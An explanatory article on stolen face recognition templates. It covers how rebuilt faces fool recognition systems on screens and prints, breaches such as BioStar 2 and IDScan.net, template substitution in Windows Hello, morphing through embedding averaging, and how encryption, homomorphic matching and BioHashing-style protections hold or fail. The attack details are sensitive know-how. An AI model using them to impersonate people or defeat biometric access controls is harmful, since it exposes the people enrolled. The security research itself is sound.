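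They scored the results with three measures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the mean squared error (MSE) between the pixels of the two images. With colour values from 0 to 1,

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(MSE)

A PSNR of 20 means a typical colour error of 10% of the full range, and a PSNR of 10 means an error of 32%. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and is 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares how a neural network represents the two images, and is 0 when they are identical.

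On six LFW photographs, the Deep Face Decoder averaged a PSNR of about 17.9 when it worked from the templates of VGG-16, an older recognition network. Its best-known rival, Mai and colleagues' NbNet, averaged about 12.5. These scores correspond to typical colour errors of about 13% and 24%. Križaj and colleagues call the Deep Face Decoder's advantage consistent, but on one of the six photographs it scored 10.6 and NbNet scored 16.4. They also took NbNet's pictures from the NbNet paper, where the templates came from a different network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training for resemblance.

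The choice of recognition network matters a great deal to these scores:

| Network that made the template | Accuracy on LFW | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.3% | 17.7–18.4 | 0.62–0.63 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.3% | 15.0–15.3 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.49–0.51 |

Images rebuilt from the less accurate recognition network's templates are more faithful to the original photograph, because those templates keep more of the pose, the hat and the background, which a good recognition network discards. A high score can therefore mean that much of the photograph survived, even if Anna is no easier to recognize.

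There is more direct evidence for Križaj and colleagues' argument. When Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel added a pixel loss to their 2024 method, the success rate fell slightly, but the pictures had fewer errors in traits such as hair colour. Match rates and visual accuracy diverged far more in Shen and colleagues' experiments with ElasticFace templates. The pixel error in the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth was 0.0417 for the full decoder and 0.0438 for a version that received the template only once, but ElasticFace accepted 98.7% of the full decoder's faces as matches for the enrolled photographs and 3.3% of the other version's. The pixel error probably misses what distinguishes one person from another, since an average-looking face can also be close to the original in colour, although the rejected faces might still have looked like the right people.

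### What human judges have recognized

Few researchers have tested whether people can recognize someone from a rebuilt face. Wenger and colleagues knew of no earlier study when they ran theirs in 2022. They recruited 200 participants online and showed them rebuilt faces, each beside the five photographs that a recognition network had ranked as most similar. For the best of the four methods, participants picked the right person 50% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. The true guessing rate may have been higher, because participants seem to have been allowed to pick more than one photograph.

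Participants were more often confident about the cleaner-looking pictures from NbNet and Vec2Face (92% and 94%) than about those from the blob method (85%), but they identified fewer of them correctly. An investigator could likewise mistakenly trust a rebuilt face because it looks like a good photograph.

Shen and colleagues reported a much higher figure in 2026. Participants in their online questionnaire saw a face rebuilt by the layered decoder and chose the original from four photographs. They were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The analysis used the 156 of 200 responses that passed a check for careless answers. In another part of the questionnaire, 85% of the votes for the best likeness went to the layered decoder and the rest to three earlier methods.

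The line-up was easy, though, because the three wrong photographs showed random people from LFW. If broad traits such as sex, age group and skin colour rule out nine strangers in ten, a participant who relied only on those traits, and guessed whenever more than one photograph fitted, would choose correctly about 86% of the time. The correct option was also the photograph used to make the template, so hairstyle or pose could have helped. The 91.8% therefore shows that the rebuilt faces preserve a person's general appearance, but it is weak evidence that someone could use them to pick Anna out from women who look like her. Wenger and colleagues' line-up came closer to testing that, but it used older methods.

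Neither study tested whether people recognize a rebuilt face of someone they know, which would be the relevant test for Anna's colleagues. People may do better or worse at this than at comparing photographs of strangers.

### Older people, darker skin and old photographs

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found the same kinds of failure in their 2024 method as in the StyleGAN3 mapping of 2023. Some of the rebuilt faces that ArcFace rejected were of elderly people or people with dark skin. The failed examples they show have similarity scores of 0.15 to 0.17, well below the threshold of 0.24. The researchers again blame unbalanced training data. The 2024 method is especially vulnerable to any bias in StyleGAN because they trained it entirely on faces that StyleGAN generated.

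The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by retraining on a balanced collection. They also give examples rather than success rates for each group, so the size of the difference is unknown. Wang and colleagues' samples are also too small to settle the question.

Age differences between photographs cause a separate problem. On AgeDB, ArcFace accepted 99.1% of Shen and colleagues' rebuilt faces when it compared them with the enrolled photographs, but only 33.0% when it used other photographs of the same people. To the software, the rebuilt face resembles the person as they looked in the enrolled photograph. An old template may therefore still get an attacker into the system it came from, but be much less useful against one that holds a recent photograph.

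### Showing the face to a camera

In 2023, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel assumed an injection attack, which bypasses the camera, "for simplicity", as most researchers do. A camera adds blur, glare and colour changes, any of which might prevent a match.

A 2024 study tested whether rebuilt faces work at a real camera. Faces rebuilt from ArcFace templates were displayed on an iPad Pro and photographed with three phones, which stood in for the system's camera. The table gives the share of these photographs that ArcFace accepted on the MOBIO dataset at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. The white-box attacker trained with ArcFace and the black-box attacker with ElasticFace.

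| How the face reached the system | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Injected as a file | 84.8% | 80.8% |
| Screen and iPhone 12 | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| Screen and Galaxy S9 | 86.2% | 77.6% |
| Screen and Redmi 9A | 86.7% | 80.0% |

The camera made almost no difference, which makes sense because the software shrinks the face to a small square and its developers trained the network to ignore lighting and camera noise. The slightly higher white-box rates for the screen are probably due to chance.

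Printed faces also work. GaFaR, an earlier method by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, rebuilds the head in three dimensions. The attacker can turn the head to the angle that brings its template closest to the stolen one, then use a flat picture from that angle. With white-box access, frontal GaFaR faces printed on ordinary paper with a colour laser printer passed ArcFace 65% to 75% of the time, depending on the phone, compared with 84% for injection. After a search for the best angle, the prints reached 83% to 85% and injection 87%. With black-box access, the prints reached 52% to 54% and injection 63%. None of these tests used a physical mask made from a template.

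Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel argue that low-resolution rebuilt faces can't be used in front of a camera, which would rule out the small pictures from most plain decoders. They did not test this, and it may not hold for the recognition step, which needs only a small image. A guard or software that detects fakes would be more likely to flag a blurry print.

### Liveness detection

The systems in these camera tests only had to recognize a face. Many products also use liveness detection, which checks whether a living person is in front of the camera. *Time-Aware Face Anti-Spoofing with Rotation Invariant Local Binary Patterns and Deep Learning* (2024) distinguishes checks on a single image from checks on several consecutive frames, which are generally more accurate. Infrared sensors add a further obstacle because a rebuilt face on paper is flat, and the attacker must present a realistic depth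 profile, for example with a silicone mask. Other systems ask the user to blink or turn their head, which a face on paper can't do.

The attacker could try to animate the rebuilt face. A replayed video imitates blinking and mouth movements and is harder to detect than a photograph, according to *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021). Wenger and colleagues noted in 2022 that free software could already turn a single picture into a deepfake video or a 3D model of the face, but they did not test either on a recognition system.

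Some earlier researchers ran rebuilt faces through a commercial liveness detector. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel point out that these researchers submitted image files that no camera had recaptured. Such files contain no paper texture or screen pixels for a detector to find. The test is therefore relevant to injection attacks, but it gives little evidence of what would happen if someone held the same face up to a door terminal.

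The closest physical evidence comes from attacks that start with photographs. In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023), volunteers wore 3D-printed pieces on their faces to impersonate other people. They deceived two commercial recognition services, a phone and an access control system, and the pieces also had a high success rate against commercial liveness services. A living wearer is much harder to tell from the genuine user than a sheet of paper is. A thief might design such pieces from a rebuilt face, but they would work only if the rebuilt face preserved enough of the target's identity. None of the studies above tested the whole sequence from stolen template to accepted mask.

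Liveness detection checks the material and movement of what is in front of the camera, so it should treat a printed rebuilt face much like any other printed portrait. If a thief already knows that the template is Anna's, a real photo or video from her social media accounts would usually be easier to get and a better match. The rebuilt face is more useful when the template has no name attached or its owner has no pictures online.

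## How do templates get stolen, and what has been done with them?

What a thief can do with a stolen template depends on what else they copy. Each part of a face recognition system stores a different mix of vectors, names and photographs.

### Where a template can leak

When Anna arrives at the office, the terminal at the door photographs her. It either computes the embedding itself or sends the photograph to a server that does. The server fetches her template from a database and compares the two. The operator regularly copies the database to a backup, and an outside supplier may run some or all of these machines. Designs differ, but a thief would typically find the following:

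| Point of exposure | What the thief would hold |
|---|---|
| Door terminal, phone or laptop | Templates of the people enrolled on that device, often with names and photos |
| Network connection | New photos or embeddings, one visit at a time, with any identity the person claimed |
| Matching server | Decrypted templates and a working copy of the recognition network |
| Vector database | Templates with record numbers, and names only if the operator keeps them there too |
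| Backup | Everything in the database on the day of the copy, including people deleted since |
| Supplier | Any of the above, for many customers at once |

Devices are exposed because they hang on walls and often store their own copy of the data. In 2024 the security company Kaspersky announced 24 flaws in a biometric terminal, made by the Chinese manufacturer ZKTeco, that can store its user database locally. Kaspersky found that an attacker could read or change the list of users and download their photos, which would make template inversion unnecessary.

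A face terminal and its server each need to verify the other's identity. Trend Micro described an older ZKTeco face terminal that lacked this mutual check, so an attacker who impersonated the server could obtain a long-lasting access token. ZKTeco later updated the software. Suprema lets customers choose whether to encrypt connections between its terminals and the server.

The matching server is the best place to steal templates for inversion. Templates protected by ordinary encryption must be decrypted there before they can be compared, and the recognition network that the thief needs may run on the same machine. A thief gets less from a vector database, which is software that finds the stored vectors closest to a new one. The thief must still identify the network that made the vectors and get access to it, and may have only record numbers instead of names.

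Operators can avoid storing templates centrally. Suprema sells an option that keeps each employee's fingerprint template on a smart card, so a thief would have to steal the cards one by one.

### The BioStar 2 exposure

Suprema also makes BioStar 2, a web-based system that controls entry to buildings. On 5 August 2019, the researchers Noam Rotem and Ran Locar, working with the VPN review website vpnMentor, found that they could read the system's database with an ordinary web browser. Suprema closed the database on 13 August. It held 27.8 million records, according to vpnMentor's *Data Breach in Biometric Security Platform Affecting Millions of Users* (2019), including fingerprint data, "facial recognition information and images of users", home addresses, logs of people's movements and passwords in plain text.

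A Suprema spokesman said the files held templates from which nobody can "reverse engineer or reconstruct a complete image" of a fingerprint or face, as Ingersoll reported in *Suprema Says Biometric Data Not at Risk, Contradicting Regulator* (2019). vpnMentor had written that the system stored people's actual fingerprints. BBC News' *Biostar 2* reports that the researchers took hundreds of sample records and used Suprema's own software to turn about half a dozen of them into visible fingerprint patterns. This helps to reconcile the two accounts, because it shows that the records were encoded, as Suprema said, but that anyone with the company's software could draw a pattern from them. Whether such a pattern counts as a "complete image" is unclear. Suprema's defence was largely irrelevant for faces, because the same database contained photographs of users.

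The size of the exposure is much less certain. The researchers estimated "at least over a million" fingerprints from their samples, since they considered it unethical to download everything. In a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *Suprema issues statement on biometric records exposure*, Suprema said that only a limited number of customers using one online interface were affected and that nothing indicated a download. The claim about downloads is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of samples the researchers had taken. However, the blogger Dissent (2019), in *Companies Puzzled After Report Says Their Biometric Data Leaked*, relayed complaints from firms that they had been mistaken for others with the same name.

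Bloomberg's *Adecco Says Data of Belgian Staff Affected by Suprema Leak* reports that the employment agency Adecco told Belgium's privacy regulator the breach had compromised fingerprints and facial recognition details of about 2,000 employees. This supports part of vpnMentor's report, which gave the same number for Adecco's fingerprints, although Adecco may have taken its figure from vpnMentor.

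In 2020 Suprema released a version of BioStar 2 that encrypts all personal data by default. Biometric Update's *Suprema launches new BioStar 2 biometric platform with upgraded encryption and cybersecurity* reports that earlier versions already secured passwords and templates. This conflicts with the plain-text passwords exposed in 2019, unless Suprema had fixed them in the meantime or the exposed database worked differently from the standard product.

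### What other breaches exposed

BioStar 2 is the only case in this table for which anyone reported exposed face templates.

| Breach | Face templates | Face photos | Documents and other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US border agency contractor, 2019 | None reported | Tens of thousands of travellers | Licence plate images |
| BioStar 2, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Fingerprints, addresses, passwords |
| Clearview AI, 2020 | None reported | None reported | Customer list |
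| Fractal ID, 2024 | None reported | Yes | Passports, licences, addresses of about 6,300 users |
| NYC Health + Hospitals, 2025–26 | None reported | None reported | Fingerprints, palm prints, medical records |
| ClarityCheck, 2026 | None reported | About 9 million image files | Email addresses, phone numbers |
| IDScan.net, 2026 | None reported | Yes | Driver's licences and other identity documents |

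US Customs and Border Protection announced in June 2019 that the breach at its contractor had exposed images of travellers and licence plates. A 2019 letter from the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner gives the number of travellers, and Biometric Update's *Data breach raises questions about Fractal ID’s decentralized identity architecture* gives the details for Fractal ID, an identity verification company.

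"None reported" does not always mean that no templates leaked, because official notices tend to use broad categories. NYC Health + Hospitals' *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says an intruder copied files between November 2025 and February 2026, apparently after a breach at an outside vendor. The notice lists biometric information "including fingerprints and palm prints", which could include other kinds, and doesn't specify whether the intruder took images of the prints or templates made from them. It also doesn't give the number of people affected, which The Next Web's *Hackers stole fingerprints and medical data from 1.8 million people* puts at 1.8 million.

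News reports can also blur the difference between photos and templates. TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* concerns ClarityCheck, a service for identifying callers and online contacts. The researcher Jeremiah Fowler found 9,042,977 of its image files in an open cloud folder, including pictures of children. But ClarityCheck says it does not use facial recognition, according to Malwarebytes' *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (2026), so it may never have had any templates. The files also show fewer people than their number suggests, because some are cropped or resized duplicates, according to 9to5Mac. Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people’s faces* (2026) adds that the folder's address appeared in the website's public code and that a second error exposed email addresses and phone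 numbers. TechRadar found no sign that anyone was selling the collection.

Data from IDScan.net, which checks identity documents for car rental firms, cannabis shops and other businesses, did go on sale. On 1 September 2026 the journalist Brian Krebs, at KrebsOnSecurity (2026), described a criminal service offering more than 153 million driver's licences. His own record contained six images of the front and back of his licence in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light. Nine friends and relatives whose licences he found there confirmed they had been travelling on or near the dates in the files.

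IDScan.net's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) confirms that someone had access to part of its cloud from April to September. It lists names, contact details, dates of birth and document numbers, but not the photographs that Krebs saw. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the notification page told search engines not to index it. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reported that the company later estimated in a filing that 13 to 15 million people were affected, and *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) gives 13 million from a subsequent filing. Repeat scans by businesses could explain the sellers' figure of 153 million only if each person was scanned about 12 times on average. IDScan.net has not explained how it arrived at its estimates.

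### No documented crime with a rebuilt face

None of these notices and reports describes a crime committed with a face rebuilt from a stolen template. The criminals they describe used easier methods. Biometric Update's *From face biometrics to ID forgeries, lax data security fuels ID fraud* describes a trade in ready-made face pictures, in which fraudsters sometimes pay people to pose for photos and videos that others use to pass identity checks. *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Mexico, covers VerifTools, a site that sold counterfeit licences and passports for the same purpose.

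This is only modest evidence that such crimes don't happen. A login with a well-rebuilt face would look like any other login in the records, and an investigator who found the picture might take it for a stolen photograph or an ordinary deepfake. Still, the most likely explanation is that few criminals have had a reason to try. They can buy photographs in bulk and use them without finding out which network made a template.

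### Injecting or replacing a template

Some uses of a stolen template require no picture. A thief who can send data directly to the matching software could submit Anna's template in place of a new embedding, and it would match the stored copy with a similarity of exactly 1. Neither the camera nor any liveness check would stop him, because the vector enters the system after both.

Two photographs never produce identical vectors, so the matching software could treat a perfect score as a sign of fraud. That check would miss a template stolen from Anna's gym if the gym uses the same face recognition network as her office, because the template would score about as well as a second genuine photograph of her. The better defence is for the software to accept vectors only from a machine that can prove its identity.

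An attacker who can write to the database can also replace Anna's template with his own. When he then shows his real face to the camera, the system identifies him as Anna. vpnMentor warned that intruders could have done this with the fingerprints in BioStar 2, or created new users with faces and fingerprints of their choice.

Researchers at the German security firm ERNW demonstrated such a substitution on Windows Hello for Business, Microsoft's system for logging in to work computers without a password. When the computer recognizes an employee's face, it releases a cryptographic key that gives access to the company's servers. The researchers' first version, which Notebookcheck reported in July 2025, altered the database that links each user's identity to a template. In the second, shown at the Black Hat security conference that August, they decrypted the templates. ERNW's blog Insinuator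 explains that an attacker can enrol his own face on any Windows machine and move the resulting template to the victim's computer. TechSpot's *New Faceplant attack exposes serious flaw* describes one of the researchers doing this on stage with two laptops.

The attacker first needs administrator rights on the victim's computer, which already allow him to do a great deal. The attack also lets him log in to other company systems as the victim. Microsoft's countermeasure is Enhanced Sign-in Security, an additional protection, according to Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business*. Making the template impossible to turn back into a face would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker does not need to know what the victim looks like. The system has to protect its templates against changes as well as copying.

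### A face that matches two people

A morph is a picture that blends two faces. If a passport office accepts one as a passport photo, both people may be able to travel on the same passport. Forgers traditionally make morphs by lining up two photographs and averaging the pixels. Colbois, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion*, average the embeddings instead and then rebuild a face from the result. For two embeddings *x₁* and *x₂* of length one, the vector that is most similar to both is

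x* = (x₁ + x₂) / length of (x₁ + x₂)

In the three-number example, Anna's template is (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) and Carla's is (0.80, −0.60, 0.00). Their sum is (1.28, 0.00, 0.64), and scaling it to length one gives (0.89, 0.00, 0.45). The two templates have a similarity of only 0.02, but this midpoint has a similarity of 0.72 to each of them.

Real embeddings leave similar room for one face to match two people. Templates of unrelated people are usually close to a right angle apart, so the midpoint is about 45 degrees from each, within the 59 degrees that Mai and colleagues' threshold allowed. At a border gate, though, the camera takes a new photograph of the traveller. Rubab and colleagues' average ArcFace scores were 0.49 for two photographs of one person and 0.08 for strangers. With those values, the midpoint would score (0.49 + 0.08) / √(2 + 2 × 0.08), or about 0.39, against a new photograph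 of either person. This is well above the ArcFace threshold of 0.24 that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel used, though on a different collection of photographs. The main difficulty is therefore to draw a face whose embedding is close enough to the midpoint.

Colbois and colleagues tried this with a plain decoder, which produces small images, and a StyleGAN mapping, which produces realistic ones. They enrolled each morph in an ArcFace or ElasticFace system, set to a false match rate of 0.1%, and compared it with other photographs of both people. When the system used the network they had inverted, the plain decoder's morphs succeeded more than 90% of the time and the realistic ones 40% to 50%. The rates were generally lower on the other network, but Colbois and colleagues still found them concerning. The plain decoder's images are blurry outside the face, so a clerk might well refuse them as passport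 photos.

The experiments started from photographs of both people, but the inversion uses only embeddings, so a thief could combine his own embedding with Anna's stolen template without ever having seen her. If he got the resulting picture enrolled as her reference photo, which is the hard part, she could keep using the door and would have no reason to suspect anything. If he has a photograph of Anna, the traditional method is still the better choice, because according to Colbois and colleagues it is typically the most effective at fooling face recognition.

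### Are faces public anyway?

A defender of face recognition can accept that all these attacks work and still doubt that template theft adds much harm. Everyone Anna meets sees her face, and it is probably online too. Vice reported that Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police forces, had collected over 3 billion photographs from social networks and other websites. A thief who knows Anna's name can look for her photograph. If he finds one, he can animate it, use it in a morph, or run it through the recognition network to compute a template. He would then learn nothing new about her face from the stolen template. The apparent absence of crimes committed with rebuilt faces fits this view.

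The argument is largely right about Anna's appearance, but her template also shows whose database she was in. Suppose a clinic stores templates beside diagnoses and leaves out the names, believing that this makes the records anonymous. A thief can match the templates with photographs of known people and put the names back, so the more public photographs there are, the more a stolen template reveals. A template from a police or casino watch list could similarly show that someone is under suspicion. Where the records include names, as in BioStar 2, the names alone show who was in the database, and the template adds little.

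The argument also doesn't hold for people who keep their faces off the internet. Larry Baldwin, an investigator at the security firm Cybera, told KrebsOnSecurity that the IDScan.net theft endangers people fleeing domestic violence and witnesses living under new identities, because they can't change their appearance enough to fool current matching software. He was talking about licence photos, but a template made before someone went into hiding serves the same purpose. A pursuer needs a second source that includes the person under the new name, such as another leaked database or a camera whose pictures they can search. Fowler, quoted by Information Security Buzz, made a related point about the ClarityCheck images when he called the face itself a search key.

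After the BioStar 2 exposure, Belgium's data protection commissioner, David Stevens, considered biometric data particularly sensitive because people can't change them after a breach as they can a password, according to Hunton's *Belgian DPA to Further Investigate Data Breach*. People can't change the face in an Instagram photograph either, so this doesn't show that a stolen template leaves someone with a photograph there worse off. It does mean that the damage lasts, since even switching to another face recognition network may not invalidate the old templates.

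Finally, public photographs are scattered and take time to collect. A thief who wanted pictures of a company's 2,000 employees would have to identify them and search for each one, and some of the searches would fail. With the employees' templates and access to the network, the thief could train Han and colleagues' mapping in about three hours and generate a portrait of every employee in another hour and a half.

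## How much do encryption and secret transforms protect?

The thief needs templates he can read to draw those portraits. An operator can store each template in a form that is useless without a secret, such as an encryption key or a random number specific to each person. The protection depends mainly on where the secret is when the thief breaks in.

### A key on the matching server

Ordinary encryption protects templates stored on disks and in backups, and templates sent over the network between the door terminal and the server. A modern cipher such as AES turns a template into data that look random. Without the key, a thief who copies an encrypted backup or taps an encrypted connection can't recover the template to run it through a decoder or a face generator.

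The matching server has to decrypt Anna's template before comparing it, so encryption doesn't protect the template there. A server that searches a large gallery will probably keep all its templates decrypted in memory to save time. An intruder who controls the running server can copy the decrypted templates or the key. Disk encryption also would not have stopped the researchers who read BioStar 2's database in a web browser, because a running database decrypts its records before answering a request.

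### Secure hardware and the user's own device

An operator can move the key and the comparison into a separate chip. Many phones have a protected processor that stores the owner's template, compares new faces with it and passes only the result to the rest of the phone, so malicious software on the main processor can't simply read the template. Enhanced Sign-in Security, Microsoft's countermeasure to the ERNW attack, also isolates face matching from the rest of Windows.

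If templates like Anna's exist only on people's phones, a thief has no central database to copy and has to attack phones one at a time. After a match, the phone's chip can sign a message with a cryptographic key. The office checks the signature, so the phone doesn't need to send the template or the match score.

This arrangement suits verification, where the system compares Anna with one template. A border agency that searches a gallery of expected travellers has to keep that gallery, and a casino can't rely on the people on its watch list to supply their own templates.

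### Comparing templates while they stay encrypted

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compare two templates without decrypting the stored one. Write E(*x*) for the encrypted version of a number *x*. With a suitable cipher, anyone can turn E(*x*) and E(*y*) into E(*x* + *y*), or turn E(*x*) into E(*kx*) for a known number *k*, without the secret key. These two operations can't divide by the lengths of the vectors, which the cosine formula requires. Serengil (2025), in *Encrypted Vector Similarity Computations Using Partially Homomorphic Encryption*, avoids the division by scaling both vectors to length one beforehand, so that the cosine is just a sum of products. For Anna, the comparison goes like this:

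1. At enrolment, the system multiplies her template (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) by 100 to get whole numbers and stores E(48), E(60) and E(64).
2. The next morning, the camera's new embedding becomes (36, 48, 80).
3. The server multiplies each encrypted number by its new counterpart, which gives E(1,728), E(2,880) and E(5,120), and adds them up to get E(9,728).
4. Whoever holds the secret key decrypts 9,728, divides it by 10,000 and compares the result, 0.97, with the threshold.

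The server handles Anna's stored template and the score only in encrypted form, but the new embedding is unencrypted. If it were encrypted too, the server would have to multiply two encrypted numbers, which requires a more powerful but slower kind of homomorphic encryption.

*IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) leaves the new embedding unencrypted and gives the secret key to a separate key server. The local server sends the encrypted scores to the key server, which decrypts them and reports the best match if it exceeds the threshold. A thief who breaks into the local server can read the embeddings of people who arrive later, but the stolen gallery looks random to him. To speed up the search, the method keeps only the signs of the 341 largest of a template's 512 numbers and sets the rest to zero. The server then only has to add and subtract, because every nonzero number is 1 or −1.

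De Micheli, Hafiz and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support*, encrypt the new embedding as well. The client (the device with the camera) holds the secret key, and the server returns only an encrypted verdict, either for the whole gallery or for each entry. Addition and multiplication can't test whether a score exceeds a threshold, so the server evaluates a polynomial that is close to 1 above the threshold and close to 0 below it. This approximation changed one decision in 2.2 million comparisons.

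The table shows how long one search takes. HERS is an earlier method that Kim and colleagues ran on the same desktop processor as their own method.

| Method | Templates searched | Hardware | Time | Storage or memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 1 million | Desktop processor | 0.06 s | 2 GB |
| HERS | 1 million | Desktop processor | 48.9 s | 16.5 GB |
| IDFace, most accurate setting | 1 million | Desktop processor | 0.75 s | 6.6 GB |
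| IDFace, fastest setting | 1 million | Desktop processor | 0.13 s | 4.1 GB |
| New embedding also encrypted | 44,228 | Server processor | 7.1 s | Up to 8 GB |
| New embedding also encrypted | 65,536 | One graphics card | 3.0 s | 48 GB card, larger galleries did not fit |
| New embedding also encrypted | 524,288 | Eight graphics cards | 0.22 s | Not stated |

The last figure is surprisingly good, because each of the eight cards searched 65,536 templates, which took a single card about three seconds in the earlier test. A newer version of the software probably accounts for much of the gain. The times exclude network delays and the client's work. The client needs extra keys that let the server rearrange encrypted numbers. De Micheli and colleagues cut these from about 15 GB to 1.3 GB, which is still a lot for a door terminal.

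Encrypted comparison is fast enough for Anna's door, which compares her with only one template. *CipherFace* (2025) measured 29 to 44 milliseconds for one encrypted cosine comparison with its smaller security parameters and 237 to 347 milliseconds with its larger ones. The loss of accuracy is also small. On IJB-C, a large public benchmark, Kim and colleagues' fastest setting lowered the true match rate at an FMR of 0.1% from 98.4% to 97.8%.

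The harder problem is that the operator in De Micheli and colleagues' design has to encrypt the whole gallery with the client's key, so a client that obtains the gallery from the server can decrypt everyone's template. Several clients would have to share one key or each have their own copy of the gallery. A dishonest client can also send a specially made vector in place of an embedding and learn about the stored templates from the answers. A dishonest server can return a false result without the client noticing. De Micheli and colleagues suggest splitting the decryption key among several parties, but leave this for later work.

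### Dividing the secret among servers

Secure multiparty computation does not depend on a single key. To store the number 48, the operator might put 70,031 on one server and 30,017 on another. These add up to 100,048, and the servers keep only the last five digits of any sum, which leaves 48. The first number is random and the second is chosen to make the total correct, so a thief who steals only one of them learns nothing about the 48. By contrast, when a template was split into fifths across five servers, one fifth was enough for a thief to rebuild a face.

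If both servers receive the new embedding, each can multiply and add its own shares, and their two results again add up to the score. To hide the score as well and reveal only whether it passes the threshold, the servers must exchange messages. De Micheli and colleagues write that most early systems of this kind were slow or needed many exchanges, and they prefer homomorphic encryption because it needs only one. Multiparty computation protects Anna as long as the servers' operators don't cooperate and no thief breaks into all the servers. If one company runs every server with the same administrator password, splitting the data among them adds little protection.

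### A different key for each person

A third approach transforms each template with a key that belongs to one person and compares the transformed versions directly. BioHashing, first published in 2004 for fingerprints, is the simplest example. The system uses the key to generate random directions at right angles to one another. It then multiplies the template by each direction, as it would to compute a similarity, and stores 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise.

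Suppose Anna's key generates the directions (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2). Her enrolment template gives 1.72, −0.12 and −0.20, so the system stores the code 100. If someone steals this code, the operator issues a new key with the directions (−1, −1, −1), (0, 1, −1) and (−2, 1, 1). The table shows the codes that different faces produce with Anna's keys.

| Face | Code with the old key | Code with the new key |
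|---|---|---|
| Anna at enrolment | 100 | 001 |
| Anna the next morning | 100 | 001 |
| Ben | 101 | 010 |
| Carla | 111 | 000 |

Anna matches herself with either key, but her old and new codes agree in only one of three positions. Real codes have hundreds of bits, and two codes made for the same person with unrelated keys agree in about half of them, as two strangers' codes do.

If the directions are completely random and stay secret, every face is equally likely to produce the code 100, so the code reveals nothing about Anna. A thief who also has the key can estimate her template by scaling the three directions to length one, then adding those with a 1 in the code and subtracting those with a 0. Scaled to length one, the result is (−0.31, 0.51, 0.80), which has a similarity of 0.67 to her template. For a 512-bit code made from a template of 512 numbers, the same calculation gives an average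 similarity of about 0.80. Two photographs of the same person have an average similarity of about 0.49 with ArcFace, so BioHashing hides very little from someone with the key.

Later methods try to lose more information, so that something remains hidden even if the key leaks.

**MLP-Hash** sends the template through a small neural network whose weights come from the person's key, then converts the output to bits. *MLP-Hash* (2022) tested it against a solver, a program that adjusts a guess until it produces the stolen code, and found it about as hard to invert as BioHashing. The paper also reports accuracy separately for impostors who have stolen the victim's key. This is useful because, when everyone has their own key, the difference in keys alone gives two people with similar faces different codes.

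**PolyProtect** replaces every five numbers of the template with one. Each number is raised to a secret power between 1 and 5 and multiplied by a secret whole number between −50 and 50, and the results are added:

p₁ = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + … + c₅v₅^e₅

The 512 numbers become 103 if the groups of five don't overlap, or 255 if each group shares three numbers with the next. The overlap improves recognition but reveals more to a thief.

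**SlerpFace** (Zhong, Mi and colleagues, 2024) turns the template most of the way towards a random vector, the key. If the two start at right angles, the usual setting stores about 0.16 times the template plus 0.99 times the key. Anyone with the key could undo this, so SlerpFace also divides the template into 49 groups, rotates each one separately and then deletes half of the numbers. Zhong, Mi and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs 3.6 attempts per group on average, and therefore 3.6⁴⁹, or about 10²⁷, to get all the groups right at once. The 10²⁷ figure holds only if the attacker can't tell when a single group is solved. An attacker who can tell needs about 3.6 × 49, or 176, attempts.

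### What a new key can and can't renew

Once the operator applies a new key, a stolen code is useless for logging in. Applying the key requires Anna's plain template, so the operator must either call her back to enrol again or wait until she next stands in front of the camera.

Researchers rate how well a thief can link the old and new codes on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1. Zhong and colleagues measured 0.94 for plain templates and 0.05 for SlerpFace. PolyProtect scores around 0.2 in tests on different photographs.

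If the old key leaks along with the old code, a new key no longer helps much, because the thief can recover an approximation of Anna's plain template and her face has not changed. Renewals may even help him, since each code with a known key gives him more equations about the same face. *Towards Protecting Face Embeddings in Mobile Face Verification Scenarios* (2021), which introduced PolyProtect, found that the solver succeeded more often as it combined more codes of one embedding. With little or no overlap, its success rate was unlikely to reach 90% even with ten codes, but a better solver now often does as well with a single code.

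### When the thief has the secrets too

The hardest condition in ISO/IEC 30136, the international standard for testing template protection, is full disclosure, in which the attacker holds the protected template and knows the method, the key and every other secret.

In *Breaking Template Protection* (2024), Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested BioHashing, MLP-Hash and homomorphic encryption under this condition. They protected the templates of public portraits with the known secrets and trained a plain decoder to reconstruct the portraits from the protected templates. They then injected reconstructed faces into an unprotected system that used the same recognition network. The table gives the attack success rates at an FMR of 0.1%. The attacker had white-box access to ArcFace and black-box access to AttentionNet.

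| Protection | ArcFace, LFW | ArcFace, AgeDB | AttentionNet, LFW | AttentionNet, AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | 95.9% | 82.4% | 72.5% | 56.3% |
| BioHashing | 92.7% | 62.5% | 66.4% | 49.3% |
| MLP-Hash | 77.5% | 36.4% | 30.4% | 13.1% |
| Real photograph of the person | 96.4% | 98.1% | 72.8% | 96.9% |

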